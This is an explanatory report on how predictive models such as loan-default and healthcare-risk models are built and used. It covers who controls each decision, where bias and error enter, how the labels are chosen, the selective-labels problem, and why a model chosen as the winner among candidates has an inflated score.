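# Training and Using Predictive Models: Who Controls Each Phase and Where Errors Enter

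## What a predictive model is, and who makes the decisions in each phase

A predictive model is a rule that turns facts about a new case into an estimate of an outcome nobody knows yet. Lenders use such rules to estimate whether an applicant will repay, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients will get worse. Developers start with past cases whose outcomes they know and search for a rule that would have estimated those outcomes well. The training phase includes everything they do before the model goes into service, from choosing the outcome and the data to fitting, selecting and testing the model. The usage phase begins when somebody applies the finished model to new cases and acts on its output.

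US bank regulators use a slightly narrower definition. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. This excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no theory behind them, such as "refuse anyone under 18".

Different organisations often control the two phases. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports, from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, that outside suppliers now provide 53% of the AI systems that matter most to UK financial firms. Only 24% of firms said they understood those outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese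 news site 凤凰网. These figures are rough, because about 100 firms completed the survey, all reporting on themselves, and "AI" covers much more than credit scoring. Still, reliance on outside suppliers seems to be growing. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) put their share of all AI uses at a third, up from 17% two years earlier.

### A loan model, from data to decision

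Suppose a software vendor employs data scientists who build a model that predicts loan defaults. A bank buys the model, and the bank's loan officers read the model's scores when they decide on applications. The vendor is the builder, the bank is the deployer and each loan officer is a user. Not everyone uses the words this way. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), for instance, uses "deployer" for whoever adapts a developer's model to a particular purpose, and treats a bank as a typical "professional user".

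The vendor starts with a table of past borrowers, one row each. Most columns hold features, which are facts the bank will also have about a new applicant: income, occupation, existing debts, and number of credit cards. One column holds the label, the recorded outcome the model is meant to predict. In this example, the vendor records whether the borrower fell 90 days behind on payments within the first year.

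Fitting means adjusting the numbers inside the rule until its estimates agree with the labels as closely as possible. The loss is a formula that measures how bad each estimate was. A common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what really happened. For a borrower who defaulted, the loss is 0.51 if the model had put the chance of default at 60%, and 2.30 if it had put it at 10%. Confident mistakes therefore add much more to the loss than hesitant ones. The fitting procedure looks for the settings with the lowest average loss.

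The data scientists fit the model on only some of the rows. Suresh and Guttag (2019), who also use a loan model as their running example in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, would divide 1,000 past borrowers into 600 for training data, 100 for validation data and 300 for test data. The fitting procedure uses the 600, and the data scientists then compare several candidate models on the 100 and keep the best. They use the 300 only after making that choice, because a model tends to look better on cases used to fit or choose it. The error on the 300 is the held-out test error, which is usually the figure given in the sales brochure.

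A vendor and a bank may mean different things by "validation". *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) notes that machine-learning engineers use the word for routine checks during training, while software engineers use it for an independent assessment of whether the system meets its users' needs. Bank supervisors use it in something like the software engineers' sense. A vendor who reports having "validated" the model may mean only the routine checks on the 100 rows.

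For a new applicant, the finished model estimates the probability of default. An estimate of 23% doesn't determine what the bank does until someone chooses a threshold, say 20%, above which the bank treats applications differently. Lowering the threshold means lending to fewer people who won't repay, but also turning away more who would have. Suresh and Guttag note that applicants and lenders will care about different mistakes, so no threshold is neutral between them.

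*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes four things that people conflate in conversation: a prediction, a recommendation, a decision and its execution. In the bank, the 23% is a prediction, and "Above threshold, suggest refusal" is a recommendation. The decision is the officer's choice whether to adopt that recommendation, and the execution is sending the refusal letter or transferring the money.

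### Eight decisions and who controls them

Between the vendor's first planning meeting and that letter, people make at least eight decisions that affect whether the letter is right.

| Decision | In the loan example | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Predict "90 days behind within a year" | Builder, unless the deployer commissions the model and specifies the outcome |
| Data | Which past borrowers and which features go into the table | Builder |
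| Model | Type of rule, loss, settings, choice among candidates | Builder |
| Test | Which cases and which measure of error | Builder; the deployer can run a second test on its own cases |
| Threshold | Suggest refusal above 20% | Deployer, often starting from the builder's default |
| Integration | What the officer's screen shows, and when an officer may depart from it | Deployer, with the builder's software as a limit |
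| Use | Approve or refuse this applicant | User, within the deployer's rules |
| Retraining | When to refit the model, and on which data | Builder does the work; the deployer can ask for it or refuse an update |

The table says "usually" because there are exceptions. *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, from the US standards institute NIST, assigns design work (objectives, assumptions, data collection) to a group that includes product managers and funders as well as data scientists, and it lists end users among the people who take part in deployment. Some banks build their own models, so the builder and deployer are the same company, though very likely two departments. NIST's *Audience* (2023) recommends that the people who verify a model should not be those who build or use it.

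In practice, the phases also don't follow such a neat order. Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022), in *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, reviewed published accounts of real deployments and warn that the phases run partly in parallel and feed back into one another. For example, a bank that finds the test unconvincing may send the vendor back for more data. The list therefore helps identify which phase a decision belongs to, but it is a poor guide to when the decision is made.

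The builder controls most of the early decisions, and the deployer lives with the results. This matters more if competent vendors could make those decisions differently, and US regulatory guidance suggests they could. The Federal Reserve's guidance describes development as involving "significant subjectivity", with the developer's judgement shaping inputs, assumptions and method. It acknowledges that a bank may never receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. Even so, it considers it sound practice for the bank to understand how the vendor designed the model and what data went into it, to have someone validate the model, and to keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. These practices are not binding, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards.

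A deployer therefore has the most influence over the early decisions when it buys the model. Before signing, the bank can ask what the label is, demand a trial on its own past applicants, or decline to buy. After signing, it mostly controls the threshold, the screen and the rules for officers. These later controls matter because, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes, harm happens in the setting to which the deployer has fitted the model. The deployer is often smaller than the builder and has less technical skill.

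The applicant controls none of the eight decisions. In CHANCE's *Who is Accountable for Data Bias?*, the data scientist Charna Parkey illustrates this with hiring software, which one firm builds and another buys. The candidates it rejects are part of neither firm.

### Where the sources of harm enter

Suresh and Guttag object to the common habit of blaming a model's faults on "biased data", because the phrase lumps together faults with different causes and fixes. They name seven sources of harm and tie each to a step in making or using a model, so the sources are fairly easy to place on the list above.

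Historical bias enters through the outcome when the records accurately describe a world that the model should not reproduce. Measurement bias can enter through the outcome or the features. It occurs when the recorded quantity is a poor stand-in (proxy) for the one that matters, or when the quality of measurement differs between groups. If one factory watches its workers more closely than another, its records will show more errors per worker even if its workers are no more careless.

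The choice of data can introduce representation bias, which means the data contains too few of some kind of case that the model will be used on. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million pictures that researchers use to train and test image recognition, took about 45% of its pictures from the United States and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it were worse at recognising a bridegroom when the photograph came from India or Pakistan. A loan vendor whose records come from one region has the same problem with applicants from elsewhere.

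Two sources of bias come from the choice of model. Aggregation bias arises when a single rule covers groups for whom the same feature means different things. For example, a dip in monthly income is a sign of trouble for a salaried clerk but means little for a fisherman. Learning bias arises when the goal used to fit the model widens existing gaps. As an example, Suresh and Guttag cite work on training methods that protect the privacy of individuals in the data. These methods limit the influence of unusual cases, so accuracy suffers most for groups with few examples.

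Evaluation bias enters during testing, when the test cases do not resemble the people the deployer will use the model on, or when a single average hides poor results for one group. In two common collections of face images, dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the pictures. A face-analysis product could fail on most dark-skinned women and still score well overall.

Deployment bias arises during integration and use. It is any mismatch between the problem a model was meant to solve and the way people use it. For example, some courts have based the length of a sentence partly on scores that estimate the risk of a future crime.

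Suresh and Guttag list no separate source of harm for setting the threshold or for retraining. A threshold can turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in refusals, which probably fits best under evaluation bias, since that includes a poor choice of error measure. Retraining can let every source in again because, as Suresh and Guttag stress, the whole process is a cycle in which decisions based on a model change the world that supplies the next batch of data.

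Separating the phases helps in choosing a remedy. An earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), opens with two engineers. One builds a smile detector and notices that it misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects more pictures of women, retrains, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague uses human ratings of job candidates to train a model that predicts who is suitable, and the model rarely picks women. He tries the same remedy, adding many more women to the data, but the model's predictions don't change.

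Adding examples fixed the smile detector because it had been trained on too few. The hiring model's problem was its label. It predicted how highly someone had rated a candidate, so if the raters marked women down, adding more women to the data would only add more marked-down ratings. Suresh and Guttag formalize this by treating data collection as a chain of functions. One function samples people from the population, and others convert what is true of each person into what the table records. Collecting more data changes the sampling but not the conversion.

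Both engineers are invented, so they illustrate the argument without testing it, but the same reasoning applies to the loan model. Suppose it overestimates the risk of lending to self-employed applicants. If the vendor's table had only forty of them, more rows should help. But the cause may instead be that self-employed borrowers often fall 90 days behind in a slow season and then repay in full. In that case the label counts good borrowers as bad, and adding ten thousand more of them will only make the model more confident in the same error. The two faults look the same to the bank, and only the builder can repair either.

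### Splitting the error of a decision

Suresh and Guttag's framework shows where a fault enters but not how large it is. To measure its size, it helps to divide the error in the bank's final decisions according to the step at which each part enters.

Let "error" mean the share of cases in which a yes-or-no call turns out wrong, and count an officer's refusal as a call that the applicant would not repay. Three distinctions are needed. One is between P, the mix of cases behind the training data, and Q, the mix that the bank meets in use. Another is between the label and the true outcome, which in the loan example is whether the applicant would repay in full if the bank granted the loan. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, draw this distinction for lending, with "loan default" as the recorded proxy and "creditworthiness" as the thing people want to know. The last is between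 the model's own call, which is its score set against the threshold, and the officer's decision. Then:

Error of the officers' final decisions against the true outcome on Q = held-out test error + (error on P − held-out test error) + (error on Q − error on P) + (error against the true outcome − error against the label, both on Q) + (error of the officers' final decisions − error of the model's own calls, both against the true outcome on Q).

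This equation is an identity, so it holds for any model and any bank. Each bracket subtracts the quantity that the previous one added, which leaves only the left-hand side. With invented numbers, it might be 7 + 1 + 6 + 3 − 2 = 15%.

| Part | Change, in points | Error so far | Who has most control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test error | 7 | 7% | Builder |
| Test gap: from the test cases to all of P | +1 | 8% | Builder |
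| Shift gap: from P to Q | +6 | 14% | Builder and deployer in part, nobody in part |
| Label gap: from the label to the true outcome | +3 | 17% | Builder, or a deployer that specifies the outcome |
| Human gap: from the model's calls to the officers' decisions | −2 | 15% | Deployer and user |

The vendor's brochure gives 7% and the bank's customers experience 15%, and neither figure is false.

The builder is responsible for the test error and the test gap. The model was wrong about 21 of the 300 test borrowers, an error of 7%, and with so few cases chance alone could move that figure by almost three points either way. A larger test would narrow the range. The gap also grows if the data scientists look at the test cases while they are still choosing a model. The 7% applies only to the 20% threshold. If the bank lowers the threshold to 15%, the yes-or-no calls change and the vendor needs to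 recompute the error.

The vendor and the bank each control part of the shift gap. The vendor decided whose records to use, and the bank decided to use the model on, say, small-business owners in another region. Neither controls the part that comes from events such as a recession. Suppose the vendor's records cover only calm years, in which the model errs 8% of the time, and that it errs 28% of the time in a recession. If 30% of the bank's applications arrive during a recession, the error on Q is 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 28% = 14%. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) analyses gaps of this form and concludes that no amount of calm-period data can close them. Penalties computed from how much crisis actually followed had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the real gaps. Penalties that relied on the chance of a crisis estimated from the training period had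 a correlation of only 0.08, which is close to useless. A bank can apparently explain this part of the error afterwards much better than it can forecast it.

The vendor set the label gap when it chose "90 days behind within a year" as the label, and officers can do little about it beyond knowing it exists. Officers do control the human gap. Guerdan and colleagues note that people making a decision can often draw on information that no model receives, such as a conversation with the applicant. Officers might use such information to take two points off the error, but they could as easily add two by overruling the model on a hunch. If they always follow the model's recommendation, the score in effect becomes the decision and the human gap is zero.

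Any part except the test error can be negative. For example, the bank's applicants might be easier to judge than the vendor's borrowers, which would make the shift gap negative and lower the error. A small part can also be the net result of larger changes that offset each other. Officers who correct five wrong calls in a hundred and spoil three right ones produce the same −2 as officers who correct two and spoil none.

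Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, used a shorter sum of this kind on real models. They built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. They split the drop into the effect of years of tuning on the old test set, the effect of the change in distribution, and chance. With 10,000 new pictures, chance could account for about one point. They could not separate the effects of tuning and distribution for a single model, but they could do so roughly by comparing many models. Newer models had had the most opportunity to benefit from tuning, yet they lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, so Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to distribution. A bank with one vendor's model can't make this comparison. If it sees an error rate of 14% where the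 brochure reported 7%, it can't tell how much of the difference comes from over-tuning and how much from its own applicants until somebody tests the model on fresh cases from P.

The sum does not capture historical bias, because a model can predict an unjust world without error. It also does not show differences between groups, since an average of 15% may be 12% for most applicants and 40% for a few. Calculating the sum separately for each group reveals these differences, provided the groups are large enough to give stable figures.

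The split is also somewhat arbitrary. The total is fixed, but the size of some parts depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the vendor had compared the label with the true outcome on its own past borrowers, before moving to the bank's applicants, and found that the error rose from 8% to 10%. The label gap would then be 2 points. Moving to the bank's applicants would raise the error from 10% to 17%, making the shift gap 7 points. The sum would be 7 + 1 + 2 + 7 − 2, which is still 15%, but one point would have moved from the label gap to the shift gap.

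Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) had this problem in *Why did the Model Fail?* when attributing a drop in performance to several simultaneous changes in the data. They average the results over every order, which gives the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. Averaging the two orders here gives 6.5 points for the shift and 2.5 for the label. If the officers' step can move as well, there are six orders, and some require figures that nobody is likely to have, such as how the bank's officers would have judged the vendor's old borrowers. A bank that wants its vendor to pay for one part of the error would do well to specify the order of the steps in the contract.

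## Choosing the outcome to predict and the data to learn from

The bank in the loan example wants to lend well, but no database records that directly, so somebody has to choose a recorded outcome to stand in for it. The label gap depends on this choice. The vendor chose "90 days behind within a year". It could also have chosen any missed payment, the money lost after the bank has tried to collect the debt, or the profit over the whole loan. Self-employed borrowers who fall behind in a slow season and then repay count as bad under the vendor's label but probably as good under the profit label, since they also pay late fees.

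### Who chooses the label, and how

Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024), in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, surveyed 188 practitioners in 25 countries and asked who handles the requirements of a machine-learning project. About 56% named the project lead, 55% data scientists and 30% business analysts. The main answers did not include the people who would use the model or be assessed with it. About 17% said nobody documents the requirements. The researchers recruited partly through their own industry contacts, so the percentages are rough.

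The available data often shape what a team chooses to predict. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Passi and Barocas spent six months with a corporate data science team and followed a project on car loans. They found that the team kept renegotiating what the problem was and rarely discussed the ethics of choosing one version over another. They give the example of an employer who wants to hire "good" salespeople. Sales are easier to measure than how personable someone is, so "good" comes to mean "has high predicted sales".

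*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, suggests why convenient labels tend to be chosen. The interviewees weighed five things when choosing a label: whether it measured the right concept (validity), how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what it cost, and whether it would carry over to other sites. They compromised on validity but were much stricter about prediction. One would not go ahead with a project whose AUROC was below 0.7. (AUROC is the chance that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) Judging validity takes several kinds of evidence rather than a single number like AUROC.

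When a label failed on one of these criteria, some data scientists swapped it for another. A project that misses the accuracy cut-off with the right label can therefore pass with a worse one. Other data scientists borrowed a formulation from earlier work. One team building an essay grader adopted the most prominent accuracy measure in the literature, and the model that scored best on it never awarded the top mark. Some students resubmitted an essay dozens of times trying to get that mark. None of the fifteen data scientists worked in lending, but a vendor with a table of repayment dates and a sales deadline faces much the same pressures.

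### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a faulty label comes from US healthcare, where hospitals use commercial models to find patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one such model's scores, inputs and objective, and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Becker's Hospital Review, citing the Wall Street Journal, named the seller as Optum.

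The model used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

The model predicted cost accurately for both Black and White patients, but it understated Black patients' health needs. Patients with the same score went on to have similar costs: at the median score, $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Their blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia were also worse at the same score. This happened because less money was spent on Black patients who were equally ill, about $1,801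 a year less for the same number of chronic conditions.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

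| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer comparing these models on overall accuracy would see modest differences and could defend choosing any model. But one race's share of the group nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom.

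Doctors' decisions did little to offset the label gap. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern, with Black patients having 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients at equal scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This change required no new fitting method or new patients, and it cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some of that improvement is expected because the new label includes health, which the test also measures. The study didn't follow patients to see whether the newly selected ones benefited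 more from the programme.

There was a practical reason to choose cost. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that hospitals collect much of their data for billing, so they have costs on record for nearly everyone. A bank's records have a similar slant because it keeps them to collect debts.

### Loans the bank never made

A bank can only learn whether someone repays a loan if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from credit, medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing.

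Suppose 1,000 applicants look identical in the vendor's table. The officers interview them all, approve the 400 who seem reliable and refuse the other 600. Of the 400, 40 (10%) default. If the bank had also lent to the 600, 210 of them (35%) would have defaulted. The default rate for applicants with these features is therefore 250 in 1,000, or 25%, which is above the bank's 20% threshold. But the vendor's table contains only the 400, so the model estimates 10% and recommends approving every applicant with these features. The held-out test doesn't reveal the error, because about 10% of the held-out borrowers default too. In the error sum, the 15-point underestimate is part of the shift gap, because P contains only approved borrowers and Q contains every applicant.

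The overall default rate is (share approved × default rate among the approved) + (share refused × default rate among the refused), or 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 35% = 25%. The bank knows both shares and the default rate among the approved, but not the 35% rate among the refused. Each remedy relies on a different assumption about that rate.

| Remedy | Main assumption | Estimate in the example (truth: 25%) |
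|---|---|---|
| Extrapolate from approved borrowers | Refused applicants would default as often as approved ones with the same features | 10% |
| Approve some refused applicants at random | The draw is truly random and large enough | About 25%, give or take 7 points |
| Compare lenient and strict officers | Officers get similar applicants and affect default only by approving or refusing | 11.5% to 41.5% |
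| Compute bounds | None about refused applicants | 4% to 64% |

Lenders call the method in the top row "reject inference". *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes it as fitting a model on approved borrowers and using its estimates as stand-in labels for everyone else. In the example this changes nothing, because the officers acted on interviews that the table does not record. Extrapolation can fail even without hidden information. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here too. One reason is that if officers refuse every applicant of some type, there are no outcomes for that type to extrapolate from.

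Random approval avoids both difficulties. If the bank lends to 60 of the 600 at random, about 21 will default, which reveals the 35% default rate. Chance could move that estimate by about 12 points either way, and the estimate of the overall rate by about 7. The bank must accept those 21 defaults and wait a year for the labels. It can treat the losses as a research cost, but a court using this method would have to release people whom a judge wanted to detain, which is much harder to justify.

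Comparing officers is cheaper because the differences in strictness already exist. For example, a stricter group might approve 400 of every 1,000 applicants, with 40 defaults, while a more lenient group approves 700 of 1,000 similar applicants, with 115 defaults. If the lenient officers approve everyone the strict ones would, the extra 300 loans account for 75 defaults, a rate of 25%. Neither group approved the remaining 300 applicants, so the overall default rate could be anywhere from 115 to 415 in 1,000. The method fails if the bank sends difficult applicants to particular officers, or if lenient officers also help their borrowers keep up with payments.

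*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) tests this idea on 10,459 home loans by hiding some of the known outcomes. The version that estimated a range of possible errors tended to be more stable than the one that estimated an exact figure. Because the researchers created the selection, the experiment provides little evidence about how often real officers meet the assumptions. The data also includes only loans that a lender had approved.

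The bounds in the bottom row come from supposing that none, or all, of the 600 would have defaulted. The resulting range of 4% to 64% is valid but too wide to show whether the default rate is above or below a 20% threshold. It narrows to 10% to 28% under the modest assumption that refused applicants are between one and four times as likely to default as approved ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for certain measures of error when a judge or officer sees information missing from the data. It obtains exact estimates only by assuming that this hidden information did not affect the decisions and that every kind of case had some chance of approval.

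De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' judgement as a label where the experts consistently agree. If every officer refuses a certain kind of application, the data scientists record it as a likely default. This supplies labels where no outcomes exist, but it risks copying a prejudice that all the officers share. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests a related method in simulations of a child-abuse hotline, where staff learn the outcomes only of calls they decide to investigate. The method performed best in every setting except the one the paper identifies as the method's failure mode.

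### Faults that a held-out test repeats

A table can leave out other groups besides refused applicants. Suresh and Guttag mention data from smartphone apps, which under-represent older and poorer people, and medical data that cover only patients whom somebody thought ill enough to screen. Records can also disappear later. If the bank's system drops loans that the bank has sold to a debt collector, the table loses many of the worst borrowers, and the bank's customers look safer than they are.

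Measurement can differ between groups even when the data include everyone. Suppose two groups of borrowers repay equally well, but one pays by direct debit and the other in cash through local agents, who sometimes record payments late. Some cash payers will appear to be 90 days behind when they are not. The model will then give cash payers higher risk scores, and people in areas with few bank branches, who often pay in cash, will have more trouble borrowing.

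A held-out test misses these errors because the data scientists draw the test rows from the same table as the training rows. Both sets omit the sold loans and count the agents' late postings as defaults. Passi and Barocas write that when training and test data share the same labelling error, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes", although data from outside the table can reveal them. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the health model by linking its scores to laboratory results and diagnoses that were not used to create the label. The bank could similarly check the payment histories of 200 borrowers marked as defaulters by hand to see how many eventually repaid. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) suggest raising such questions before building anything, when a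 team can still change the label or abandon the project.

Past decisions can also distort a correctly measured label. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital model that learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of readmission. Doctors had been sending these patients to intensive care, and the better care lowered their risk. If a hospital withheld intensive care because of the low scores, it would remove the cause of the good outcomes. Loans have the same problem, since a higher interest rate can itself make default more likely. A model already in use can alter its own future labels in this way. Liu and colleagues recommend writing the decision into the prediction. The vendor would estimate how often people like the applicant would default on a particular loan at a particular rate, rather than how often such people defaulted in the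 past. That requires a record of the terms each past borrower received, and enough variation in those terms to compare them.

### Whether to predict individuals at all

Wang and colleagues think such repairs often miss a larger problem. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and base a decision about that person on the prediction. The term covers the loan model, but not software that applies a welfare office's written rules or a program that imitates past essay graders.

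"Against Predictive Optimization" draws on a review of 387 articles, reports and web pages that yielded 47 possible examples, and it studies eight consequential ones. It raises seven objections, including proxy labels and unrepresentative data. Another is that accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions. A school may correctly predict that a student will leave, but tutoring won't help if the family is moving away. Social outcomes are also hard to predict, and a calibrated model cannot in general give two groups equal rates of false alarms when the outcome is more common in one of them. The last two objections are that people game the model once they know what it rewards, and that a proper appeals process uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

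Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show why theirs is an exception. A post on AI as Normal Technology describes their list of 27 questions for challenging a particular system. Their argument depends on the objections being hard to fix together. For example, experiments could show which decisions help which people, but they take years and must suit each site, which removes the main appeal of these models, that they are cheap and work anywhere. The eight cases are weaker support for a conclusion about all such systems, because the researchers chose them for their severity, spread and documentation. They show that the objections recur, but not that such systems usually do more harm than good.

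Defenders reply that most of these objections apply to people too. Without a model, a judge decides whether a defendant goes home before trial, and the judge is also predicting. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and often biased. Liu and colleagues argue that evaluations should compare a model with what the organisation would do without it, which they call the "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term they take from Johnson and Zhang.

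Kleinberg and colleagues made the best-known comparison of this kind in their 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City. They faced the selective labels problem, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a new crime outside, so they used differences between judges. They took defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and asked which of them an algorithm would have jailed to match the detention rate of stricter judges. They concluded that ranking defendants by predicted risk could reduce crime without jailing more people, or reduce jailing without increasing crime.

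This is strong evidence that judges misjudge risk, but it comes from a simulation in which judges follow the ranking. Real judges may ignore it, or may care about things outside the label, such as whether a defendant will lose a job. Not every tool beats human judgement, either. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no criminal-justice expertise predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that could draw on 137 features. Results from tools in use are also mixed. Liu and colleagues report that a data-driven advising programme raised graduation by 7 percentage points in a randomised trial at Georgia State University, while a dropout-warning system in Wisconsin seems to have had little or no effect.

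The reply is most convincing where somebody must judge each person anyway, as with bail and loans. It is less convincing where the organisation could address the problem without judging individuals. A court worried about missed hearings could look for ways to help defendants attend, an option that a comparison between judges and algorithms would not include.

Even for loans, the bank could use a simple scoring formula instead of the vendor's model or unaided officers. Wang and colleagues note that such formulas, which a clerk can work out by hand, match machine learning on a range of tasks. The bank could compare its officers, the formula and the model on the same label, with the same allowance for refused applicants. If the model beats the formula by only a point, the bank may reasonably prefer the formula, because a refused applicant can check it and point out a mistake.

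## Fitting candidate models and selecting one

Once the vendor has a label and a table of past borrowers, its data scientists usually fit dozens of models before choosing one. How they compare the models affects how much anyone can trust the chosen model's score.

### The procedure and its choices

The data scientists first split the table's rows into training, validation and test sets. A random split gives all the sets the same mix of cases. A split by date, with the newest loans in the test set, better matches how the bank will use the model.

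Fitting is easiest to follow in logistic regression, a standard simple model for yes-or-no outcomes. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The fitting procedure starts with arbitrary weights and corrects them over and over. For each borrower, it changes each weight by

step size × (outcome − estimated probability) × feature value,

where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. This is the direction in which the cross-entropy loss falls fastest. If a borrower with large debts defaulted and the model had put the chance at 10%, the difference is 0.9 and the weight on debts rises. If the model had said 90%, the difference would be 0.1 and the correction a ninth of the size. The procedure stops when further corrections barely lower the loss. Gradient-boosted trees, a popular alternative, add up many small decision trees, each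 fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left.

Data scientists choose the type of model, the loss and the hyperparameters, which are settings that fitting doesn't adjust, such as the step size or the depth of a decision tree. Ashmore and colleagues note that engineers choose the type of model to suit the problem and the data, but often also rely on personal experience.

Tuning means refitting with different hyperparameters and comparing the results on the validation rows. Suppose trees two levels deep misclassify 11% of training borrowers and 12% of validation borrowers. They underfit because they are too simple. Trees fifteen levels deep misclassify 1% of training borrowers but 14% of validation borrowers, so they overfit by matching details specific to individual training borrowers. Five levels might give 6% and 8%, and the data scientists would keep that setting.

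| Step | What the data scientists choose | How a wrong choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Random or by date; size of each set; whether one borrower's loans stay together | Error jumps on later loans or new customers |
| Fit | Type of model, loss, features | High error on training and validation rows alike |
| Tune | Hyperparameters | Low error on training rows, much higher error on validation rows |
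| Choose | Number of candidates, measure for comparing them | The winner does worse on the test rows, or a trivial rule does almost as well |
| Test | When to open the test set, what to report | A wide margin of error, or several "final" tests |

In the loan example, if 24 of the 300 test borrowers defaulted, the trivial rule of predicting no defaults would misclassify 8% of them. The vendor's 7% error rate would then be only one percentage point lower.

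A test set can also contain too few of the outcomes the model is meant to predict. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) re-examined a civil war model whose test data contained only 11 outbreaks. Its reported AUROC was 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95. Nine of the 12 civil war papers they checked gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models.

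### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose the vendor fits 50 candidates that would each correctly classify 80% of new borrowers, and compares them on 500 validation cases, where their mistakes are independent. The standard deviation of each score, or the typical amount it varies by chance, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 80 + 2.25 × 1.8 = 84% on the validation cases, but its accuracy on new borrowers is 80%, the same as that of the other candidates.

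Choosing the winner did no harm here, because no other candidate was better. But it would be a mistake to advertise 84% as its accuracy. If the candidates differ in true accuracy, part of the winner's lead is real. For example, if their true accuracies vary as much as their scores vary by chance, the winner will keep about half its lead on new cases.

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. The best of 10 would score about 83%, and the best of 1,000 about 86%. More validation cases greatly reduce it. The best of 50 would score about 81% with 5,000 cases, but almost 89% with only 100, as in the vendor's original split.

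Choosing the best of several real candidates inflates its score less than it would if their mistakes were independent, because candidates trained on the same rows make many of the same mistakes. A case that every candidate gets wrong lowers all their scores, so it can't put one ahead of another. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training. On average, two copies disagreed on about 16% of ordinary test pictures. Each copy was right about 76% of the time, so if their mistakes had been independent, they would have disagreed on more than a third of the pictures.

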